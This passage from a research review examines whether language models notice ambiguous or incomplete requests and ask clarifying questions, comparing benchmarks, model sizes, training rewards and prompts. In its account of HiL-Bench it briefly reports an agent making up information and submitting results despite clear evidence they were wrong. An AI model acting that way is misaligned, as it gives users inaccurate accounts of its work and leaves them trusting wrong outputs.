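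At each turn, the model must either ask a question or answer the request. It should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after any other reply. The score is the share of correct choices. Luo and colleagues determined the correct choice from the type of user instead of labelling every conversation by hand. They tested ten models, but only two families at more than one size.

| Model | Average over user types | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
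|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 57.9% | 87.4% | 50.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 74.7% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.2% | 53.4% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 77.1% | 83.1% | 64.2% | 61.7% |

The larger model has the higher average in both families, but "consistently" is too strong, because the small Qwen model scores higher than the larger one on the first turn. The small Llama model averages 71.2% across user types but scores no more than 53.4% at any turn, so the two sets of results probably come from different set-ups. The direction of the differences is therefore more reliable than their size.

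The small Qwen model's good first-turn score may reflect little more than a tendency to start with a question. Every request is ambiguous at the first turn, so a model that always asks a question would score 100% there. Once the user had replied, this model mostly answered. It chose correctly between answering and asking again after 96.6% of the precise replies, but after only 36.5% of the vague ones.

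A model's tendency to ask or answer also affects its average. Four of the six users call for another question, so a model that always asked would average 67%, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 64.2%. A fairer measure weights the two situations equally, by averaging a model's mean score with those four users and its mean score with the two who call for an answer. A model that always asks or always answers scores 50% on this measure. Both small models score 65%, the larger Llama scores 72% and the larger Qwen 75%. Qwen's gain from size is slightly smaller than on the simple average, but the larger model still leads in both families, so the larger models do seem better at telling when a question is needed.

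Size helped far more with some kinds of ambiguity than with others. When a request could refer to several people or things, such as "Who is the real Spider-Man?", the small Llama model asked a question at the first turn only 3.5% of the time, while the large one did so 76.5% of the time. When a request left out a place, the rates were almost equal, at 60.0% and 62.4%. This may be because a model must know of several Spider-Men to notice the first kind of ambiguity, whereas a missing place is obvious from the request.

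### Why the same two models give different results

The studies' different metrics don't seem to explain their different results. Recall ignores unnecessary abstentions, while ClarifyMT-Bench penalises unnecessary questions. But Kirichenko and colleagues also calculated scores that account for unnecessary abstentions, and model size made little difference to those either.

The number of turns explains part of the disagreement. AbstentionBench scores a single reply to each question. On the first turn of ClarifyMT-Bench, the larger Qwen model was 8.5 points behind the smaller one, but by the third turn it was 16.5 points ahead, perhaps because it was better at judging whether the user had supplied the missing information. The number of turns doesn't explain the Llama results, though, because the larger Llama model was already 30 points ahead on the first turn.

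The remaining possible explanation is that the tasks differ. AbstentionBench gives credit for caveats as well as questions, while ClarifyMT-Bench requires the model to choose between asking and answering. If the small Llama model tends to add a caveat where the large one asks a question, the two would look equally good on AbstentionBench and very different on the first turn of ClarifyMT-Bench, which is roughly what the researchers found. Rescoring the AbstentionBench replies so that only questions to the user count would test this. If the large model then scored higher than the small one, part of what ClarifyMT-Bench measures would be a preference for asking over adding caveats, and not the detection of ambiguity.

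### Listing the readings and noticing that there are several

Older results on size are easy to misread. In 2024, Saparina and Lapata tested models without any special training on Ambrosia, their set of questions about databases. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean the classes that all the gyms share or a separate list for each gym. They told each model that a question might be ambiguous and asked it to write a database query for each reading. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best, finding 30.7% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 64.5% for clear ones. The 8-billion-parameter version found 18.0% and 45.4%.

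The rise in recall on ambiguous questions from 18% to 31% may show only that the larger model writes better queries, not that it detects ambiguity better. If a question has two readings, a model that never notices ambiguity and always writes one query can find at most half of the correct queries. Its recall on ambiguous questions will therefore be about half its recall on clear ones. That comes to 23% for the small Llama model and 32% for the large one, and both models did slightly worse. The share of ambiguous questions for which a model found every reading is more informative, and it rose from 0.1% to 1.9%. Saparina and Lapata mention similar failures in earlier work, including AmbiEnt, a 2023 test that uses ambiguous pairs of sentences.

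Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). With the right prompt, larger models were better calibrated about whether their own answers were correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Calibration of this kind is a different skill from ambiguity detection. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty that comes from the model's limited knowledge from uncertainty that comes from the question. More knowledge could help a model answer a question about an obscure fact, which has one answer, but "Who won the championship in 2024?" would still have many. A model could become very good at judging the first kind of question as it grows and still miss the ambiguity in the second.

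The distinction also matters for measurement. Many methods rewrite a question in several clearer ways, have the model answer each version, and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues prove that this can both miss ambiguity and find it where there is none. A model that knows about only one championship may name the same winner every time, which makes an ambiguous question look clear. A clear question looks ambiguous if the model gives different answers to two rewordings that mean the same thing. By this measure, a larger model could seem better at detecting ambiguity only because it knows more facts.

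They propose leaving out the answers and measuring only how much the rewritten questions differ in meaning. They compare methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen clear one, which is 50% for guessing. Their method averaged 63.3% over three sets of questions, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers.

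In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) measured how many readings of an ambiguous question each model knew enough to answer. One of their questions is who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one, so a model that knows only the later film has only one answer to consider. The researchers wrote a clarified question for each reading and counted how many each model could answer reliably. Larger and more capable models could answer more, but even GPT-5.5 fell well short of answering them all.

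They also asked each model once to list all plausible answers, and compared the list with the readings the model had shown it could answer. The score penalizes both missing and wrong answers. On 100 carefully checked questions, the average score was 23% for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, 41% for Qwen3 with 30 billion, 59% for GPT-5.4-mini and 68% for GPT-5.5. The rise looks steady, but the OpenAI models differ from the Qwen models in much more than size. On Ambrosia, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4-mini.

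In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by asking models whether a question was ambiguous. On two sets of text questions, models with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters all had an AUROC between 50% and 55%. There is no sign of a trend, and one of the sets has only 200 questions, so chance alone could produce differences of this size. On one of two sets of questions about images, the score rose with model size from 36% to 59% to 72%, but again the three models came from different families.

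These results are compatible if listing readings and noticing ambiguity are separate skills. A model might name both actors when asked for every possible answer, yet not recognise that the original question is ambiguous. Some models recognise ambiguity when asked about it, although Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, report that these models rarely ask the user for clarification. Whether ambiguity detection appears to improve with model size may depend on the prompt.

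### Scores that fall as models grow

The clearest example of this comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the winning entries, including "Into the Unknown", which tests whether a model can tell which information is missing. In one question, Eric has bought all the ingredients for fish tacos but decides to make grilled fish instead, and the model has to choose the fact that would best help explain why. One option is that Eric was not missing any ingredients, which the story has already made clear. The other is that one of his guests has a gluten allergy.

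In most model families, larger models chose the redundant fact more often. Gopher and Chinchilla got much worse at their largest sizes, and every family's largest model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. An assistant with this bias might ask the dog's owner to confirm the dose per kilogram, which she has already stated, instead of asking for the dog's weight. GPT-4 did well on the task, so performance may have fallen and then recovered across generations of OpenAI's models, but the researchers were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as GPT-3.

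PaLM gives a cleaner answer. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested versions with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the contest's 11 winning tasks. On six of the tasks, scores fell and then rose again. "Into the Unknown" was not among them, and PaLM's performance on it still declined with size. The shape of the curve changed when the researchers changed the prompt:

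| Prompt | PaLM's scores on "Into the Unknown" as size increases |
|---|---|
| The question alone | fall |
| One solved example first | fall, then rise |
| One solved example with written reasoning | rise throughout |

With the plain example, even after the recovery, the largest model did only about as well as the smallest or worse. With written reasoning, the three larger models' scores improved greatly.

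Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier, distracting task, which here would be choosing the option that best matches the story. Under this explanation, a small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model has learned to match, which leads it to the wrong option, and a large enough model can ignore the match and look for what is missing. Wei, Kim and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. If it is right, a falling score can be a sign that a model is partway to an ability, and a forecaster who expected the decline to continue would be wrong about the next model. The same four models produced all three curves, so at least some of the decline reflects how they approached the question rather than a limit on what they could do.

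### Whether any of the curves jumps

Most of the other comparisons by size involve two models per family, which is enough to show a rise but not whether it is gradual or sudden. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on impossible maths problems, with a prompt that allowed them to say "I don't know". On one set of hard problems, the abstention rate of DeepSeek's models rose from 21% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 14 billion, and Qwen3's rose from 47% at 8 billion to 54% at 14 billion. On easier word problems, both families gained only about two percentage points. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, found that abstention improved with size within two Qwen families, but that larger models from other families were not reliably better.

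Testing an intermediate model size can show that an apparent leap is gradual. *Drivel-ology* (2025) tests whether models understand remarks that sound like nonsense but have a deeper meaning, which is closer to intent inference than to ambiguity detection. On its hard multiple-choice questions in English, Qwen3 scored 6% with 4 billion parameters, 27% with 8 billion and 46% with 14 billion. The paper calls the rise from 6% to 46% a leap, but the middle score is about halfway between the two, so the improvement over this range was steep but gradual. In the same study, larger models were not consistently better at recognising such remarks, and with Mandarin prompts the 8-billion model did best.

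None of these studies shows a clear jump in ambiguity detection. Scores change least with size for Llama models with Meta's post-training and for models that only had to say whether a text question was ambiguous. Scores rise with size when models have to decide between asking and answering, when they list the possible answers, and when they have all had Tülu's post-training. Of these studies, only "Into the Unknown" reports a score that falls and then rises with size within one model family, and this happens with only one prompt.

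The lack of a visible jump is only weak evidence that no jump occurs. Among the comparisons that show a rise, PaLM is the only family with four sizes, and the wide gap between its 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter models could hide a jump, as it could in the 2022 graphs.

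## Do models ask when the goal is unclear?

An assistant can notice that the terrier's weight is missing and still reply with a number of milligrams. Asking depends partly on how inclined a model is to ask, so the curve for asking can differ in shape from the curve for understanding, and one can even rise while the other falls.

The definition that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give for the value of a question helps to explain why. They compare two ways for the same assistant to continue from the same point in a conversation:

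value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result of carrying on

Suppose an assistant would get the dose right 50% of the time without asking for the weight and 95% of the time after asking, a gain of 45 percentage points. A more capable model might find the weight in a message from last month and be right 90% of the time without asking, so asking would add only 5 points. If interrupting the owner is as bad as losing 10 points of accuracy, the first model should ask and the second should not. A drop in how often models ask can therefore be a sign that they are better at inferring intent. Asking can also become more useful as models improve, because a model that ignores or misreads the owner's reply gains nothing from it.

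### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Of these, 575 are ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. The models had to answer the questions in one test and judge whether each question was ambiguous in another. The table shows seven of the ten models.

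| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

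Apart from GPT-4, the models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, yet none asked the user about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise the ambiguity but don't show it. The gap is real, but the models are worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than the first column suggests, because most of them also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question gives scores between 51% and 62% for the ten models, while random guessing would give 50%.

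On the same average, OpenAI's models rose from 52% (GPT-3.5) to 55% (GPT-4), 59% (GPT-4o) and 62% (GPT-4.1). Each step of three or four points could be chance, though the total rise of nearly ten points probably isn't. Their scores for recognizing ambiguous questions alone varied much more, at 65%, 15%, 80% and 76%. GPT-4 scored so low because it called questions ambiguous much less often, but it distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones about as well as the other three models. Size made little difference within families. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one, and the full versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored two to four points higher than their "mini" versions.

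Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, so it was not singling out the ambiguous questions. (The two Claude models are version 3.5 in the paper's text but version 4.5 in one of its tables.) Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions to 2.4%. The prompt instructed the models to answer the question, which may have made them less likely to ask for clarification.

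Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found a much higher rate in models they queried in May 2026. They removed the main subject from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 31.7% to 35.9% of these prompts, but on fewer than 2% of the complete questions, so they were clearly responding to the missing subject. The results show no sign that size affected the rate. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, asked or declined on 33.1% of the incomplete questions and OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 120 billion, on 31.7%, though these models differ in much besides size.

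The two studies probably got different results mostly because they used different kinds of question. A question about "this chief" is clearly missing a name, whereas "Who played Annie?" looks complete to anyone who knows only one of the films. The figure of about a third also includes refusals, so models asked clarifying questions less often than that.

When the five models answered the incomplete questions anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions. Only 27 of their 471 answers mentioned that something was missing or named the person they had assumed, so a user would have had little chance of noticing the guess. Sadi and colleagues also found that both human raters had marked many requests for the missing information as wrong answers, and they had to relabel 247 replies. Training a model on the original labels would have taught it to treat asking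 as a mistake.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Missing information often comes to light only after work has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built 300 tasks in which this happens. The tasks are for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Half require a change to a large body of code, and half require an SQL database query. Human annotators put three to five obstacles, called blockers, into each task. Some blockers are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others are ambiguous or contradictory instructions.

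The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. This is a language model that supplies the hidden fact if a question is aimed at one of the blockers, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The annotators chose facts that an agent could neither look up nor guess, and Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. Their main score, Ask-F1, combines two quantities:

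precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. If the score were a simple average of recall and precision, it would be 44%, and an agent could score well by asking about everything.

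In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The third column shows results when the agent had all the information from the start, and the fourth shows results when it had to ask.

| Task | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
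| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Code | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Code | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

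The models failed in different ways. On the SQL tasks, which have about four blockers each, the two OpenAI models asked between one and two questions per task. More than half of their questions were relevant, but they asked too few. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and wasted nearly two-thirds of them. Claude asked 4.5 questions per task and found slightly more blockers than Gemini.

Trinh and colleagues blame the collapse on poor judgement about when to ask, not on a lack of technical skill. That seems right, since the same models usually succeeded when they had the information. But the pass rule makes their judgement look worse than it is, as in the calendar example with four missing facts. If Claude has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 36% of the time. Its measured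 pass rate was 39.3%. The same calculation gives 33% for Gemini, which passed 35.3%. It doesn't work for GPT-5.4, which passed 17.3% of the SQL tasks against a predicted rate of less than 1%, presumably because it asked several good questions on some tasks and none on others.

Agents also seem to need to work on a task to find the gaps in its instructions. When Claude could read the SQL task and ask questions but could not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Tests that score only a model's first reply may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in a long task. Claude also did not always ask when it noticed a problem. A language model used to classify failures attributed 20 of Claude's on the SQL task to pursuing the wrong aim or making up information. In eight of these, Claude submitted a result despite clear evidence that it was wrong, although it could have asked.

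### From 1% to 32% in one version

The newest models on the benchmark's leaderboard are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it leaves out models released later in 2026. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both passed 39% of the SQL tasks, while on the code tasks Opus 4.6 passed 9% and Opus 4.7 passed 15%. OpenAI's pass rate on the code tasks rose far more, from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 32% for GPT-5.5.

Recall on the code tasks roughly doubled, from 27% to 55%, though a graph of pass rates would make the change look like a new ability. If a task has three blockers, a recall of 27% implies a pass rate of about 6% over three attempts, and a recall of 55% implies 42%. With four blockers, the figures are 2% and 25%. The code tasks average between three and four blockers, so the rise in recall is enough to explain most of the leap in pass rate. On the SQL tasks, where GPT-5.4 had already done better than its recall implied,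 a similar rise in recall lifted the pass rate only from 17% to 27%.

None of this shows that recall itself improved gradually, because nobody has tested a model between the two versions. We also cannot attribute the improvement to scale, because OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models differ in size or training.

### Too many questions and too few

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks automatically, which let them control how much was missing. A language model first splits the instructions into separate pieces of information, each of which describes the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It scores each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales, for how badly the task needs it and how easily an agent could guess it. The two scores are then combined:

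priority = need × (1 − guessability)

A necessary piece of a task scores 1 if nobody could guess it and 0 if it is easy to guess. The researchers deleted one or two pieces from each task and had agents attempt the shortened version several times to check that the loss mattered. This check also caught deletions that left a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

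The finished collection has 285 incomplete tasks. The table shows results for three models on two of the collection's three parts: MCP-Atlas, which tests using many software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairing code. A simulated user knew the deleted information and supplied it if the model asked. As in HiL-Bench, a pass means at least one success in three attempts.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Passed with no user | Passed with a user |
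|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts on the tool tasks but only 11% on the coding tasks, so testing it on either set alone would give a misleading picture of how often it asks. It had somewhat less need to ask about code, because agents could reliably complete 35 of the 100 coding tasks without the deleted information, and Sonnet had the best result without a user, at 79%. But GPT-5.2 started ten points lower and reached 91% by asking, so Sonnet would probably have passed more tasks if it had asked more often.

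A model can also ask too many questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points from having a user available, but GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 questions in the attempts where it asked any, compared with 1.11 for Sonnet. A language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked something, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In Scale AI's summary of *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and Denton write that the models that did not over-ask were much more likely to under-ask. The judge's figures support only a weak version of this claim. Across the five models, over-asking ranged from 8% to 38%, while under-asking stayed between 21% and 31%. GPT-5.2 asked the most and still missed something important in about a fifth of the attempts in which it asked, so a model can evidently ask too many questions and still fail to ask the important ones.

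### Size when the training is the same

The models in these comparisons come from different companies, so the comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size. Two studies trained models of several sizes in the same way. In CLEAT, the agent attempts a task several times from the same point, with and without asking a particular question. CLEAT uses the difference in results to train a small additional network, the controller, to predict how much each question helps. It also uses these attempts to train the agent to choose questions and use the answers.

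Huang and colleagues applied this to three sizes of Qwen3. One of their tests, AskMind, consists of problems with necessary information removed. Coverage is the share of problems on which the agent resolves every missing point before it answers.

| Qwen3 size | Coverage before training | Coverage after training | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.5% | 27.6% | 36.9% |
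| 4 billion | 24.2% | 34.9% | 48.4% |
| 8 billion | 26.4% | 31.7% | 49.9% |

Before training, coverage was nearly flat across model sizes. After training, it peaked at 4 billion parameters, while accuracy kept rising slightly. One explanation is that the largest model could more often answer correctly without asking about everything, so some questions were less useful. The peak may also be partly due to chance, since it is only three points high and the 4-billion results varied by about two points between training runs. A companion test, in which the user's request contains a false premise, showed no such peak, and coverage after training rose with model size from 36.2% to 51.5% to 59.8%.

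Another of their tests, IN3, checks whether an agent asks questions when instructions are vague and proceeds when they are clear. Untrained Qwen3 models made the right choice 65.7% of the time at 4 billion parameters, 67.0% at 8 billion and 70.1% at 14 billion, a gain of about four points from more than tripling the size. The trained 4-billion-parameter model, with its controller, reached 84.0%, about 18 points above the untrained model of the same size.

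Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning and found a larger effect of size. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards two things besides a correct answer. The first is asking at the right time. The second is asking a useful question, which they measure with an unchanging copy of the model:

usefulness = log P(right answer, given the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

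A reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 50% has a usefulness of log 5, or about 1.6. In one example, a financial table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for an amount without naming the year. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user restated the question, and the model answered incorrectly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

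After training, the 3-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 53.9% of the ambiguous questions in a financial test and 17.9% of the clear ones. The 7-billion-parameter model did so on 87.3% and 26.0%. The difference between the two rates grew from 36 to 61 percentage points, so the larger model not only asked more often but was also better at choosing when to ask. However, Li and colleagues tested only two sizes and trained each model once.

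Even the better model would ask for clarification too often in practice. About 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its requests would be unnecessary. That share would be higher if ambiguous questions were rarer in real use.

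Trinh and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions, using 120 tasks of each type. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On 30 new tasks of each type, its precision, recall and pass rate all improved. Training on SQL alone improved its questions about code, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of things to check in a database. They did not train a model of any other size.

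### How a reward or a prompt can make asking jump

CIGAsk also shows how much a model's asking behavior can change while its size stays fixed. The reward for asking at the right time adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear question. Answering a clear question without asking leaves the score unchanged. The table shows four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with different rewards. All four were rewarded for correct answers.

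| Additional rewards | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% |

A graph that left out the reward and showed only the dates of the models would suggest that an ability had suddenly emerged. The arithmetic of the reward explains why the change is so large. Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that a question is ambiguous. Counting only the reward for timing, asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average, and answering earns −0.3q. Asking is better when

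q > 1/3

More generally, if b is the bonus for a needed question, m the penalty for missing one and u the penalty for an unnecessary one, the model should ask when

q > u / (b + m + u)

Suppose that a model gives most ambiguous requests a probability of around 40%. With all three amounts at 0.3, the cut-off is one-third, so the model should ask about them. If the developer raises the penalty for unnecessary questions to 1.2, the cut-off rises to two-thirds, and the model should stop asking about almost all of them, even though its estimates have not changed.

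As models scale, they can also start asking much more often without any sudden change in understanding. Suppose the cut-off stays at one-third while three successively larger models give the same ambiguous requests probabilities of 25%, 30% and 35%. The estimates improve in even steps, but the first two models should never ask and the third always should. In real models the rise is less abrupt, though still present, because their estimates vary from one request to the next and they choose their words partly at random. A sudden rise in asking is therefore poor evidence that models have suddenly become better at detecting ambiguity.

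If training had only made the CIGAsk model more willing to ask, the odds of it asking a question should have risen by roughly similar factors on clear and ambiguous requests. Adding the reward for timing alone raised those odds about 34-fold on ambiguous requests and about sixfold on clear ones. The model had apparently also learned to tell the two kinds of request apart better, or to act on a distinction it could already make.

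Prompts can have a similar effect with no training. In the CIGAsk study, a prompt that told the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to ask first made it ask every time, and a prompt for a direct answer made it never ask. When the prompt left the choice open, the model asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones. Prompting changed how often the model asked, but it didn't teach the model when a question was needed.

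Pu and colleagues tested subtler prompt changes on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added one of three notes about the user to the model's system prompt and counted the questions it asked across 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks. The last column shows how much access to a user increased the share of intermediate goals the model reached.

| Note in the system prompt | Questions asked | Gain from having a user |
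|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

A few sentences about the user more than doubled the number of questions the model asked, but the benefit did not grow in proportion. Removing a note that the user was busy added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Adding a note that the user was waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. Most of the questions that mattered were among those the model asked even when told the user was busy.

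Records of real use are hard to interpret because changes outside the model can also affect how often it asks questions. If a company reports that its coding agent stops to ask twice as often as it did a year ago, the new model may be better at noticing unclear requests, but the company may also have rewritten the system prompt or added a button that makes questions easier to answer. Users may also have started giving the agent longer and vaguer tasks, which would lead to more questions even if the model had not changed. To isolate the model's effect, the company would have to run the old and new versions on the same requests with the same prompt and tools, and include enough clear requests to compare how often each version asks unnecessary questions.

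## Can a sharp rise be forecast?

Developers can run an old and a new model on the same requests to see what has already changed, but before training a larger model they want to know what will change next. How steep the rise is then matters less than whether they can predict it from the results of smaller models. A company can prepare for a steep rise if it expects one, but may be unprepared for even a gradual rise that it doesn't expect.

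### One size, two kinds of result

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) that models of the same size can split into failures and successes, which is one obstacle to forecasting a sharp rise. In their main experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The 200 models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. They varied the number of layers from one to 12 in one series of models and the width of the layers in another.

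The most common score jumped at a certain size. The share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually, apart from a jump between two and three layers, and so did the average score of those models.

Suppose that the ability to handle the two-dog request works like this, and that 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. A failed run scores 5% and a successful one 90%. The average score over many runs then rises steadily, from about 14% to 39%, 65% and 82%. But a developer who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, most often between the second and third sizes, and a 25% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one.

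In Zhao and colleagues' second task, counting, one choice of seed produced a jump and another produced an almost straight line. As layer width increased, average accuracy fell and then rose because fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths, even though the successful runs kept improving. Chance differences between runs could therefore explain some published U-shaped curves, though nobody has checked this for "Into the Unknown".

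Successful addition runs still appeared suddenly once models had three layers, which suggests that the skill needs a minimum model size, well below the size at which most runs learn it. The models also still formed two groups when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so the scoring rule can't fully explain these jumps.

Their experiment on grammar is closer to intent inference. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, much as the labels in AmbiBench fit two features. Moving the first auxiliary verb or the main one turns "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question. The rules give different results only when the first auxiliary isn't the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." With three layers, the models averaged around 70% on such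 sentences. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. These models settled on a rule during training, whereas a model tested on AmbiBench has to choose one from its prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train many from scratch, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and trained them on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters scored either near 0% or at least 25% on MMLU, while the copies with 1.5 billion all scored around 25% or above. Random guessing gives 25%, so the split mostly separates models that had learned to reply with a letter from those that had not.

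van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found highly consistent training with a few outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5%. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, whose accuracy varied greatly on several benchmarks even when the order of the data was fixed. An average over many tasks can stay level while single tasks swing, so a forecaster interested in one ability needs to know how much that ability varies. For intent inference, nobody seems to have measured this.

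### From compute to loss to score

The most common forecasting method has two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text. For each task they measured the task loss, which is the model's error in predicting the text of the correct answer. They fitted it with the usual scaling law:

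L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy:

accuracy = floor + range / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

Here L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. To forecast a large model's performance, researchers use the first formula to predict its loss from its planned size and amount of training data, then put that loss into the second formula.

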